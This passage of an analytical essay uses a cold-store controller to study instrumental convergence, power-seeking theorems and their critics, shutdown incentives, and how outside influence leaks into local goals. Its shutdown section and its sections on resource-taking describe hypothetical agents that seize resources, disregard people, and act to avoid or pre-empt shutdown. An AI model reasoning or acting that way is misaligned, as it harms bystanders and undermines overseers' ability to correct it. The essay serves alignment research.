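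This influence reaches the target through the agent. Fuel, spare parts and the technician who repairs the compressor can affect the temperature in the same way, so the causal interface has to include the power supply and the condition of the equipment at each hour. An engineer who tested only the wall would miss both. They matter because the target requires continual cooling. If the wall stayed between 2 and 8 degrees all day, air that started in range would stay there, and a power cut would make no difference.

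### A farm with spare fuel

Suppose the compressor runs on a diesel generator with 24 litres in its tank, and can always keep the store in range while the generator has fuel. Doing so for the day takes 20 litres if it is mild and 30 if it is hot, and the probability of a hot day is again 0.2. A farm several kilometres away has 40 litres of diesel in a shed. Nothing on the farm warms or cools the store, but the controller can send a driverless van to fetch the fuel.

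| Choice | Litres the van burns | Litres it brings back | Litres left for the generator | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Trip 1 | 4 | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| Trip 2 | 4 | 8 | 28 | 0.8 |
| Trip 3 | 4 | 2 | 22 | 0.8 |
| Trip 4 | 6 | 1 | 19 | 0 |

Only trip 1 makes the controller better off. Trip 2 brings back more fuel than it burns, but 28 litres is still too little for a hot day and more than enough for a mild one. Trip 3 wastes fuel the controller didn't need.

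If V(x) is the best chance of success with x litres, a trip that burns b litres and brings back g is strictly worth taking when

V(24 − b + g) − k > V(24),

where k is any penalty that the controller's utility attaches to the trip itself. In the table, k is zero.

### A universe of separate regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a general model of such cases to test *instrumental convergence*. This is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival.

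Their universe consists of regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and a region's next state depends only on its present state and the action there. The agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, and each region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Returned and new resources join the pool, and the agent can use them in any region at the next step. This pool is the only link between regions. It can include technology as well as fuel and matter, so the model can represent a distant region that the agent cannot affect until it has the means to travel there.

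Each region has its own utility function, and the agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states. To fit the cold store into this model, we can add a record to the store's state that switches permanently to "failed" the first time the temperature leaves its range. The model has no chance events, so when the weather is uncertain we have to compare expected utilities instead.

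An agent is *indifferent* to a region if its utility is the same whatever state the region ends up in. A controller with a purely local goal is by definition indifferent to every region outside the target.

A *null action* produces no new resources, but it may still change the region. Pouring the farm's diesel onto the ground would be a null action for the van, because the controller would gain nothing from it. The theorems are therefore about whether an agent takes things from a region, and they don't rule out damage that an agent could do there without taking anything.

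A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that returns everything it uses at every step and at some point produces something new. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. If the farm's tank stood uphill from the store and the controller could open a valve between them, getting the fuel would be a free lunch. If the controller had to send an electric van that came back fully charged, getting the fuel would be a cheap lunch. The diesel van in the table does not qualify because it burns fuel on the way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the idea with solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. Read strictly, their definition excludes the panels too, although an agent might still build them.

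A cheap lunch is *compatible* with the agent's plans for the other regions if it uses only resources that those plans leave idle.

### Never worse off, or strictly better off

The first lemma starts with a plan that takes nothing from a region the agent is indifferent to. Suppose a compatible cheap lunch is available there, and the agent adds it to the plan. The lunch returns what it used at each step, so the agent has at least as many resources as before and can still do everything else it had planned. The other regions therefore end in the same states, and since the agent doesn't care how this region ends, its utility is unchanged.

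So if the original plan was optimal, the plan with the lunch is too. This proves the first theorem, that when an optimal plan has a compatible cheap lunch, at least one optimal plan takes something from the region. The theorem shows only that the two plans tie. A controller with 30 litres in its tank can open the farm's valve without loss, but it does equally well if it leaves the valve shut.

The second theorem gives the condition for a strict gain. Let u be the best result the agent can achieve elsewhere without taking anything from the region. If a compatible cheap lunch would supply the resources for a plan that does better than u, then every optimal plan takes something from the region, because a plan that takes nothing achieves at most u. The controller with 24 litres meets this condition, since its best chance of success is 0.8 without the farm's fuel and 1 with enough of it.

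A third theorem covers agents that care about the region to a limited extent. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most 0.1, a gain of 0.2 elsewhere still guarantees that the agent takes something. The theorem gives no guarantee for the same gain if the region's state can change utility by as much as 0.3.

When two options are equally good, the agent's goal doesn't determine which it chooses. The imaginary agents in Tarsney's paper choose between such options at random. If one of them faced ten separate ties, each between taking something and leaving it, it would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving everything alone. A small penalty for each trip to take something would make staying at home strictly better in all ten cases, but it would not prevent a trip that raised the chance of success by more than the penalty.

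Tarsney draws a similar distinction for power in general. An option that lets an agent do everything another option does, and more, cannot lower the agent's expected utility, but the agent may have no use for the extra possibilities. His strictest condition requires the option to extend, in every direction, the range of probabilities the agent can bring about. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others then does strictly better, because it can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The proof covers local goals too, but no option can meet this condition for a controller that can already make success certain, because it has no probability of failure left to shift.

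### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also work through an example in which every region contains the same number of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get a unit of energy, which permanently turns that bit into X. It can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it gives some regions more weight than others.

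In a simple example, two regions have three bits each. The inner region starts as 000, and each 1 there is worth one point. The outer region starts as 101 and is worth nothing to the agent. Using only the inner region, the agent can burn one bit and use the energy to set another to 1, for a score of 1. If it burns all three outer bits instead, it can set all three inner bits to 1, for a score of 3.

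In general, the agent burns all the bits in a worthless region, or all but one, provided that the other regions start with at least as many 0s as a region has bits. This condition matters for local goals because it requires the agent to have enough uses for the energy. If the inner region had started as 110, the agent would have needed only one unit of energy, so burning one outer bit would have been worthwhile and burning the other two would have made no difference.

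If the agent gives the outer region some weight, it also changes that region, setting the bits there to 1 or burning them and leaving at most one 0. People who lived there and had arranged its 0s and 1s for their own purposes would lose that arrangement.

### When the agent leaves the outer region alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent will not leave people alone unless its utility depends on the state of the region where they live. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both of them worked, includes an important qualification: the resources have to be worth more than it costs to extract them. For a local goal, an agent may have no reason to take supplies from a region in any of these cases:

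- **The supplies cannot raise the chance of success.** The generator may already have 30 litres, or the compressor may be broken, in which case fuel is no help. If fetching the fuel also costs nothing, this is a tie, and the agent might take it anyway.
- **Extraction costs more than it yields.** We have to measure both in expected utility, because litres can be misleading, as trip 2 shows. When every possible trip lowers expected utility, the agent leaves the farm alone.
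- **No route exists.** A controller that can only turn a dial cannot fetch fuel, however useful the fuel would be.

The agent is certain to leave the farm's fuel alone only if no route exists or every route makes it strictly worse off.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that Earth's resources would take too much effort to extract. They cite estimates that each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in living matter. They add that richer supplies elsewhere, such as sunlight in the asteroid belt, would not protect the Earth, because the agent could take both.

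This last argument assumes that the agent can always use more energy. The store needs an average of 22 litres of diesel a day, which contains about 800 million joules, roughly what the sun delivers to 80 square metres in a day. Once the controller has enough from one place, it has no strict reason to take more from another. If there were a one in a thousand chance of a heatwave that required 40 litres, a further 10 litres would be worth 0.001, so whether the controller should fetch them would depend on the drawbacks of doing so.

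The model also predicts that the agent trades with people only while trade serves its goal better than force. If stealing might get the van impounded, a controller that needed 10 litres would buy them from the farmer to avoid losing the van, not out of concern for the farmer.

### What the critics dispute

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, like Gallow, distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent would pursue. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that the theorems do not establish the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reaches the same conclusion about the leading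 informal arguments.

He finds the result about indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising, and compares their indifference to his own lack of concern for the coffee beans he grinds every morning. A controller with a purely local goal cares as little about the farm. The objection that most agents might have other values therefore doesn't undermine the theorems for local goals. It does limit what follows from them, because the second theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something, and that might be just 10 litres of diesel.

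Thorstad also objects that the Bit Universe does not explain why designers would give a low weight to the region where people live. A local goal would explain this, because a designer who asks only for a cold store gives everywhere else a weight of zero. The designer could add a weight for the farm, but then the goal would no longer be local, and the weight would have to reward the right things. For example, an agent that valued a full shed might stop the farmer from using the fuel.

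He also suggests multiplying an action's utility by γ, the probability that people would not judge it catastrophic, or by γ². We can apply the same idea to lesser harms, with γ as the probability that people would find the action acceptable. Suppose γ is 0.85 for trip 1 and 1 for staying at home. Multiplying by γ gives the trip a score of 0.85, which still beats the 0.8 for staying at home, but multiplying by γ² gives it 0.72, so the controller stays at home. Thorstad accepts that there may be good replies to such proposals. One difficulty is that the controller would need a model of what people outside the store think to estimate γ reliably.

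He also finds it odd to credit an agent with enough intelligence to overpower humanity but with preferences as simple as those in the Bit Universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, as a related limitation, that their agent finds the best plan however hard it is to compute. We therefore cannot use their model to predict when a real system with limited computing power would start to take resources.

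If we draw an agent's desires at random, as Gallow does, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. This is no longer true once we know that the agent wants the store to stay cold. Gallow also notes that models like this one leave out any preferences the agent has about its own choices. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to collect resources. A controller that cares only about temperature has no such preference, but its designer could add one as a penalty on trips.

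People sometimes reply to Gallow that acquiring resources would have very little downside for a superintelligence. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say how small it is without knowing the agent's desires. This point is less reassuring when the goal is purely local, because the farmer's loss is not a downside for the controller. The only downsides are the fuel, the time and the risk to the store.

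Tarsney criticizes the regional model for assuming so much about the environment, including separate regions and particular rules for resources. We can check those assumptions for the cold store. If smoke from a fire at the farm could drift into the store's ventilation, the regions would not be independent, and we would have to add that path to the graph.

The cold store also illustrates Tarsney's proof that we often can't rank options by power without knowing the agent's goal. Suppose the store can end up frozen, cold, cool or warm. One piece of equipment lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. Another lets the agent choose one outcome to have a probability of 1/2, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/6. If only freezing spoils the goods, the first always succeeds and the second succeeds with probability 5/6. If the goods have to be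 cool, the probabilities of success are 1/3 for the first and 1/2 for the second. Neither gives more power for every goal, but once we know the goal we can calculate which is better.

### Shutdown and the length of the task

In the regional model, the agent stands outside its universe, so nothing can switch it off. As a crude remedy, Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that the agent could lose all its useful actions if certain regions enter certain states. For the cold store, one such region would be the room that contains the controller's computer. The controller may have a reason to protect that room even though its utility does not depend directly on the room.

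The strength of that reason depends on whether a single act can finish the job. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk by Soares, uses the task of filling a cauldron and then discusses the problem of suspend buttons. Suppose the cauldron must be full at noon, and a robot would fill it at eleven. Switching the robot off at ten would make it fail, but switching it off at half past eleven wouldn't affect the goal unless the cauldron leaked. If the cauldron has to stay full until midnight and water evaporates, the robot has to keep topping it up, so a shutdown in the afternoon could matter.

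The cold store has a lasting goal of this kind. With the wall at 25 degrees and the air at 5, switching off both the controller and its compressor at hour 22 lets the air warm to 8.8 degrees by hour 24, which fails the goal, while switching them off at hour 23 lets it reach only 7, which meets it. A controller that predicted the earlier shutdown could cool the air to 2 degrees by hour 22, so that the air would reach only about 6.4 by hour 24.

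The store needs cooling, but not necessarily from this controller. If this controller would succeed with probability 0.99 and a replacement with probability 0.95, shutdown lowers the probability of success by 0.04. If the replacement were just as good, shutdown would not change that probability, and if it were better, the controller would have a reason to favor shutdown.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that, for goals that require continued operation, shutdown before the horizon makes success less likely. The argument does not depend on drawing goals at random, so Gallow's objections to that method do not apply. The paper concedes that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it does not predict what an agent will do. In the cold store, a controller that can only turn a dial cannot resist shutdown, however much shutdown would set back its goal.

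Other arguments about shutdown rely on counting the agent's options. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues in which shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Most ways of assigning rewards to states make some other state better, so most agents avoid shutdown. He replies that designers could replace this state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep. By the same counting, most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland and stay there. A cold-store controller would have no such preference, because its success depends on whether the store stays cold while the controller is in Dreamland.

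In a related example from Gallow, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If it plays, it has a 1 in 6 chance of dying, and if it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices later. The cold-store controller would refuse to play if the safe option let it go on cooling, since each round would cut its chance of success by a sixth.

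A longer horizon makes the controller depend more on the outside, even if the target stays the same size. Suppose the controller has a 0.001 chance of breaking down in any hour, and it fails if it breaks down without spare parts. Without them, its chance of getting through one day is about 0.976, so spare parts can raise its chance of success by at most 0.024. Its chance of getting through a year without them is less than 0.0002, so spare parts could raise its chance of success from almost 0 to almost 1. The generator would also need about 8,000 litres of diesel over the year, 200 times what the farm has in its shed.

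## Measuring what leaks through an imperfect boundary

Suppose pumped water holds the cold store's wall at a constant 15 degrees, but there is a gap under the door. On hot days warm air gets in, and the store settles at 5.2 degrees instead of 5. The graph now has an arrow from the weather to the store that bypasses the wall, so the graphical tests no longer rule out that a forecast could be useful. But the milk is just as safe at 5.2 degrees. Most real boundaries have gaps, and to decide whether they matter we have to measure the *leakage*, the influence that outside variables still have on the target when isolation is only approximate.

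### Three ways to measure a leak

One measure is the conditional mutual information that Critch uses for infiltration, here between an outside variable and the target, given the boundary.

Another measure is the change in the target's probability distribution. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any single event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

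We can also measure the change in achievable value, which is the outside variable's value of information or value of control.

These measures can give conflicting results, as a comparison of the gap under the door with a water main in the street shows. The main bursts on one day in 1,000 and floods the compressor. The store now holds vaccines, so success is worth 1,000 instead of 1. The controller can switch to a backup compressor on the roof for a penalty of 5. Without a warning, its best policy is to leave the backup off and lose an average of 1 a day. With a warning, it uses the backup only when the main is about to burst, for an average penalty of 0.005 a day.

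| Leak | Information about the store's temperature | Average change in its distribution | Value of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap under the door | 0.72 bits | 0.32 | 0 |
| Water main | 0.011 bits | 0.002 | 0.995 |

From the weather, we can tell exactly which of two temperatures the store will settle at, but both are safe, so a forecast would never change the best setting. The water main carries about a sixtieth as much information, but a warning of a burst is worth almost as much as a whole day's success was in the original example. Being able to prevent the burst would be worth slightly more, at 1. The average change in the distribution also ranks the leaks in the wrong order. If we instead use the greatest change, comparing a hot day with a mild one and a burst with no burst, both leaks score 1.

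Still, if utility varies by at most R with the target, a warning can't be worth more than R times the average change in the distribution. For the water main, this limit is about 2. Pinsker's inequality gives a similar limit from the information alone, but it is much looser, at about 63. Neither result gives a minimum value, because a large change may make no difference to the goal.

### How influence fades with distance

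In a long row of cold stores that share walls, each with its own controller, a store's temperature in the next hour depends on its own temperature and cooling, and on the temperatures of the stores on either side. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, study networks like this, with examples from traffic lights, epidemics and wireless communication. The number of possible states of a whole network grows exponentially with the number of agents, so they wanted to know how much of the network each agent could ignore.

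Let Qᵢ be the expected total of store i's future rewards, given the starting states and actions of every store in the row and a fixed policy for each controller. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ times its face value, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. The network has the *exponential decay property* if changing everything more than k steps away from i in the graph changes Qᵢ by at most

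cρᵏ⁺¹,

for some constant c and some ρ below 1, whatever k is.

With discounting, this always holds if rewards lie between 0 and some maximum r. Influence moves one link per step. After one step, store i's state can depend only on how its immediate neighbours started, and after two steps on the stores up to two links away. A change more than k links away therefore can't affect any reward before step k + 1. From then on, it can change each reward by at most r, so the total change is at most

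rγᵏ⁺¹ + rγᵏ⁺² + rγᵏ⁺³ + … = rγᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − γ).

This is the decay property with c = r/(1 − γ) and ρ = γ.

Suppose r is 1 and we are willing to ignore a change of 0.1. If γ is 0.9, we need 0.9ᵏ⁺¹ to be at most 0.01, so the smallest k is 43. If γ is 0.99, we need 0.99ᵏ⁺¹ to be at most 0.001, so the smallest k is 687. k rises partly because the greatest possible total reward rises from 10 to 100. If we instead ignore a change of 1 percent of that total in each case, k is 43 when γ is 0.9 and 458 when γ is 0.99, so an agent that cares more about the future still has to take account of more of the network.

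Distance here means the number of links in the graph, which can be very different from physical distance. A power station 200 kilometres away is one link from every store it supplies.

A fixed horizon gives a sharper result than discounting. If the goal covers only 24 hourly steps, a store more than 24 links away cannot affect it, because any influence would arrive too late.

### Why real influence is often smaller

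The bound assumes that a distant change arrives at full strength, but such changes usually weaken on the way. Qu and colleagues tested their learning method on a row of eight nodes with γ = 0.7, where each node's state and action are either 0 or 1. Only the first node earns a reward, which is 1 whenever its state is 1, and it reaches that state only if the second node was in state 1 one step earlier. When any node from the second to the seventh chooses action 1, its next state is certain to be 1 if its right-hand neighbour is in state 1, and has a 0.8 chance of being 1 otherwise. The best policy is for every node to always choose action 1.

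They let each node learn from neighbourhoods of different sizes, k. Performance improved with k, but only slightly beyond k = 1. For k = 1, the bound allows the first node's value, which is at most 3.33, to change by up to 1.63. If every node follows the best policy, we can calculate that starting the third to eighth nodes with states and actions of 0 instead of 1 lowers the first node's value by only about 0.18. The first node copies any change in the second node's state in full, but each node from the second to the seventh passes on only a fifth of a change in its right-hand neighbour's state.

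The bound also shrinks if the effect of each node's starting state fades over time. Suppose that after t steps, the distribution of a node's state and action is within total variation distance μᵗ of its long-run distribution. The decay rate is then γμ instead of γ. With γ and μ both 0.9, the k we need for a tolerance of 0.1 falls from 43 to 22.

The derivation assumes that each controller acts locally, setting its cooling from the state of its own store or, in an extension, from its neighbours' states as well. If every controller responded to an electricity price set at a central exchange, a change at the far end of the row could alter the price and so affect store i within a few steps. The exchange would then have to appear in the graph as a neighbour of every store.

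As long as no such shortcut exists, nothing that happens more than k links away can change store i's rewards before step k + 1, however often someone intervenes there. The bound rγᵏ⁺¹/(1 − γ) therefore also limits how much store i can gain from knowing how the distant stores start or from being able to set their temperatures.

Links can also be temporary, as when a lorry connects two warehouses for an afternoon. Qu and colleagues describe later work on networks where links appear at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with distance. A weaker form of decay holds in these networks, but the case where links can change in any way remains open.

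### Goals without discounting

For some goals, such as keeping the store in range as much of the time as possible over many years, the distant future matters as much as the present. An influence that takes 1,000 steps to arrive then matters as much as one that arrives at once. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, point out that the decay property can fail in this setting, because these networks can encode problems known to be hard, such as colouring a graph so that no two neighbours match.

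They prove that the decay property holds again if interactions are weak. Let Cᵢⱼ be the most that changing node j's present state can shift the distribution of node i's next state, measured in total variation distance. If the sum of Cᵢⱼ over j is at most ρ for every node i, and ρ is below 1, the decay property holds with c = r/(1 − ρ). With discounting, the rate improves to γρ. For example, if each of store i's two neighbours contributes 0.2 and the store itself contributes 0.4, then ρ is 0.8. The table gives the k we need for a tolerance of 0.1 when r is 1.

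| Discount factor | Any interactions | Weak interactions, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 687 | 16 |
| No discounting | No guarantee | 17 |

Weak interactions therefore remove most of the penalty for caring about the distant future. But the condition is hard to meet because a store's contribution to its own total includes the effect of its cooling. If the cooler is strong enough to decide the next state by itself, it contributes 1 and the theorem no longer applies. The row of eight nodes fails the condition for this reason, although influence clearly fades there. Qu, Lin and their co-authors found that the property usually held in numerical tests on randomly generated networks.

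*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition and divides an agent's error into two parts. One comes from ignoring everything beyond k links and shrinks as k grows. The other comes from representing the remaining information with a limited number of parameters, and it may grow with k because there is more information to represent. Increasing k may therefore make an agent with limited memory perform worse.

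They also show that local learning can go wrong even without leakage. Suppose two agents each choose a or b, and they share a reward of 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. If each currently chooses a with a probability below 1/3, each can improve the average reward by choosing b more often. They end up both choosing b and receiving 1, although they would receive 2 if both chose a. The decay property limits how much distant events change the value of a policy, but it doesn't ensure that agents making local improvements will find the best policy.

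An agent can also ignore some nearby variables. It may need the temperature of the store next door, but not the state of its lights or its stock list. Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Meets Locality*, start with the variables that directly affect an agent's reward and trace the causal arrows back one step at a time, keeping only the variables they reach within k steps. For discounted rewards, ignoring everything else changes the value by at most 2rγᵏ⁺¹/(1 − γ), twice the earlier bound. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, k rises from 43 to 50, but the agent can leave the lights and the stock list out of its model. The method requires knowing the causal arrows or learning them from data.

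### When the forecast of outside influence is wrong

Influence-based abstraction, which replaces the outside with a forecast of its effect on a local model, loses nothing if the forecast is exact. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, calculate how much an agent can lose if it is not. Let I be the true distribution of the influence source given the local history, and Î the forecast. Their *1-norm* distance is the sum of the differences between the probabilities they give to each outcome. An agent that plans perfectly with the wrong forecast loses at most

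2h²|R| × the greatest 1-norm distance between I and Î over all times and histories,

where h is the number of steps and |R| is the size of the largest reward or penalty in one step.

The proof starts from an existing upper limit on the loss from planning with the wrong transition probabilities. Congeduti and colleagues then show that the errors in the local model's transition probabilities are never larger than those in the forecast, because the local model only averages over the influence source. The horizon is squared because the forecast can be wrong at every step, and each mistake can affect all later rewards.

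This bound is often too loose to use directly. In the earlier example, the probability of a hot wall in the afternoon was 0.22, so a forecast of 0.2 has a 1-norm error of 0.04. For a controller whose reward is at most 1 per hour over 24 hours, the bound on the loss is 2 × 24² × 0.04, or about 46, which is nearly twice the maximum total reward of 24. In the single decision we considered, the forecast error causes no loss, because high cooling is the better choice whenever the probability is above 0.11.

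Congeduti and colleagues also ran experiments in which a neural network learned the forecast from simulations. In each one, they computed the best policy for the resulting local model and measured how well it worked in the full simulation:

- A rover earned 10 for reaching its target and lost 0.5 for each failed move. The network had to predict whether a satellite would send a route, and it learned from 10,000 simulated runs of 6 steps. After 6 passes through the data, the rover's policy was already close to optimal. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the bound would have required every forecast probability to be right to within 0.0007.
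- A traffic light controlled one of four intersections for 4 steps, and the network had to predict the cars arriving from two lanes. The policy improved significantly as the network trained. One of the two measures of forecast error had a correlation of 0.638 with the value lost.
- Two firefighters protected a row of three houses for 4 steps. One of them could see only two of the houses and had to predict the state of the third and what the other firefighter would do. With 100,000 simulated runs, its results also improved as the forecast error fell.

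These tasks are all very short, so they are weak evidence about goals that last for hundreds of steps.

Another problem is that the network learns to reduce its average error, whereas the bound depends on its worst error. Congeduti and colleagues expect a low average to mean a low maximum in many problems, and they suggest that future bounds might use averages instead. This could fail for the water main if the pressure always drops before a burst. A forecast that ignored the pressure would be right on 999 days in 1,000, with an average 1-norm error of only 0.002, but the controller would lose the whole 0.995 that the warning was worth.

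### When a leak is too small to act on

Even when a boundary leaks, an agent's best policy is to leave the outside alone if the most it could gain by observing or influencing the outside is less than what it would lose by doing so, with both measured in the agent's own utility.

The decay bound turns this rule into a maximum distance. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that gives up at least 0.1 to take any action outside has no reason to act on anything more than 43 links away. If that minimum is 0.01, the distance is 65 links, and if it is 0.001, the distance is 87, so each tenfold reduction adds about 22 links.

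The limit on the gain has to cover all the leaks together. If three leaky doors each make a forecast worth 0.04, one forecast that serves all three might be worth up to 0.12. That could justify giving up 0.1 to get the forecast, though no single door would. Adding up the separate values can also underestimate the total, since the encrypted forecast and the coin toss were worthless alone but worth 0.08 together.

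The rule's effect depends on how the agent maximizes. Suppose the controller's current plan keeps the store in range with probability 0.995, and stopping an outside leak would raise this to 0.999. A controller whose utility includes a penalty of 0.01 for acting outside will ignore the leak, because the gain is only 0.004.

An agent that loses nothing by acting will stop a leak if doing so brings any gain. The decay bound doesn't rule this out, because cρᵏ⁺¹ becomes very small but never reaches zero. The agent lacks a reason to act only when the gain is exactly zero, for example because the effect would arrive after the horizon or because no possible observation would change its choice. Even then it is indifferent and might still act. Real agents are rarely in this position, since they can't spend the same time on two leaks.

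Some agents, like the superintelligence that wanted the car to be red, care only about making success as probable as possible. Such an agent places no value on energy or money in themselves, but its actions can still lower the chance of success. If sending a robot to seal the gap carries a 0.001 risk of spoiling the goods, the agent still sends it, because the overall probability of success rises from 0.995 to 0.998. Further actions could then gain at most 0.002, so the agent would stop if every other action outside carried a risk of 0.003. A more capable successor might find actions with a risk of 0.0001, and so might not stop there.

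An agent satisfied with a 0.99 chance of success would keep its present plan and ignore the leak, even if it could stop the leak without giving anything up. Its decision depends on the margin above that threshold. If the cooler wears out and the plan's chance of success falls to 0.988, stopping the same leak would raise it to 0.992, so the agent now has a reason to act. If reaching the threshold takes priority over everything else, the agent will stop the leak whatever else it has to give up.

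A threshold also does not determine which plan the agent considers first. Seizing the power station might keep the store cold with probability 0.9999, so it passes the test, as does staying at home. The designer could tell the agent to choose the plan with the lowest penalty among those that reach 0.99, but then the result again depends on what the agent penalizes.

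## Checking whether any physical target is isolated enough

The cold store's causal graph has only a handful of variables, but the gravity of every lorry, mountain and star acts on the air inside. We therefore need to check whether leaving out nearly everything is physically justified.

### Events too far away to matter in time

Relativity guarantees that no influence travels faster than light, so an event can affect a target at a given time only if light from the event could reach the target by then. The events that meet this condition make up the target's *past light cone* at that time. Elga's *Isolation and folk physics* gives the example of a rock on a desk. Light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to arrive, so nothing happening on the Sun now can affect the rock in the next ten seconds.

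The same calculation gives the greatest distance from which a new event can affect a goal that starts now:

| Horizon | Greatest distance | What lies within it |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | 1.1 billion km | The Sun and Jupiter |
| A year | 1 light year | The planets, but no other star |
| A million years | 1 million light years | The disc of the Milky Way, but not the Andromeda galaxy |

Earlier events can act from further away. If a star four light years away exploded four years ago, the light could arrive tonight.

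The guarantee also rules out few influences from nearby. Light can cross a distance equal to the Earth's diameter in a twentieth of a second, so relativity alone would allow a blink on the far side of the planet to move the rock a second later. Elga points out that predicting exactly what the rock will do in the next 0.05 seconds would require knowing the exact present state of the entire Earth.

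An event outside the light cone can still be evidence about the target. Suppose a solar flare has sent particles towards both Mars and the Earth. A reading on Mars this minute may show what is about to hit the Earth, but it cannot yet affect the Earth or inform an agent there, because no signal from Mars can outrun light. Quantum entanglement can also produce correlations between distant measurements, but nobody at either end can use them to send a signal.

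### How a distant gram of matter disturbs a gas

No known material shields a target from the gravity of objects inside its light cone. A metal box keeps out electric fields, but not the gravitational pull of a passing lorry. A 40-tonne lorry ten metres from the cold store pulls on it about three billionths as strongly as the Earth does. This makes no difference to the milk, but it soon changes the paths of the air molecules, because their collisions magnify small differences.

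Bricmont's *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* gives a simple example of such magnification. The procedure multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by 10, drops the whole-number part of the result and repeats. If two starting numbers differ only in the twentieth decimal place, their results clearly differ after about 20 steps.

Collisions between molecules have a similar effect. If a molecule is off course by a small distance x, it hits the next molecule at a slightly different spot and leaves at a slightly different angle. The change in angle is about x/r, where r is the radius of a molecule. After the molecule travels a distance λ to its next collision, it is off course by about xλ/r. In air, λ is about 350 times r, so each collision multiplies the error by about 350.

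The French mathematician Émile Borel argued in *Le Hasard* (1914) that even a tiny, very distant mass would upset any prediction of how the molecules in a gas will move. Later writers often describe a gram of matter moving one centimetre on a distant star, a version that seems to come from the physicist Léon Brillouin. We can make a rough estimate for a gram four light years away by treating the molecules as hard spheres that obey Newton's laws:

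1. Moving the gram one centimetre further away changes the acceleration of a molecule here by 2GMs/D³, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass, s is the distance moved and D is the distance to the gram. This comes to about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁵ metres per second squared.
2. If every molecule accelerated equally, they would still collide in the same way. What matters is the difference in acceleration between two neighbouring molecules, which is about 10⁻⁸⁸ metres per second squared.
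3. In the 0.16 billionths of a second between collisions, this difference shifts one molecule relative to the other by about 10⁻¹⁰⁸ metres.
4. Each collision multiplies the shift by 350. After 39 collisions, or about six billionths of a second, it is larger than a molecule.

From then on, some molecules miss others that they would have hit. The change in gravity takes four years to arrive, but then it disrupts the collisions almost immediately. The result does not depend much on the details. Even if the errors grew 1,000 times more slowly, the predictions would fail within about six millionths of a second.

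In 1978, the physicist Michael Berry published a more extreme version in which he imagined removing a single electron at the edge of the observable universe. He found that the molecules' paths would become unpredictable after about 50 collisions. The method above gives 54 collisions for an electron ten billion light years away.

These estimates describe a classical gas, in which every molecule has an exact position and speed. Real molecules obey quantum mechanics, and Berry (2001) explains in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics* that an isolated quantum system cannot behave chaotically. The calculations therefore measure how sensitive the classical model is, and we should not read them as predictions about individual molecules in the store.

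### Why large-scale events remain stable

The philosopher Bertrand Russell raised a related problem in a 1913 essay. We say that striking a match causes it to light, but wind or damp could prevent this. To guarantee the effect, we would have to include the whole environment in the cause, and that never occurs twice. According to Ross and Spurrett's *Notions of Cause*, Russell argued in the essay that the idea of causation is irrelevant to science and that metaphysics should eliminate it.

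In 1979, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright replied that practical reasoning requires causal knowledge. The neighbour's thermometer illustrates this, because it predicts the heat in the street but cannot change it. Eagle (2007) argues that we can answer Russell's explicit arguments by loosening the connection between causation and determinism, so that a cause can raise the probability of its effect without guaranteeing it.

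Elga accepts that an ordinary object's exact behaviour depends on a huge region of the world, but argues that its rough behaviour usually does not. His argument has two parts.

Distant events make only tiny differences to the forces on an ordinary object. The strong and weak nuclear forces fade rapidly beyond the scale of an atom. Electromagnetic forces reach further, but few large objects near us carry a strong charge. Gravity acts strongly over long distances, but the large masses around us move so little or so slowly that we can treat their pull as constant. Elga notes that objects as large as the Earth are an exception, because the Moon pulls unequally on different parts of the Earth and causes tides.

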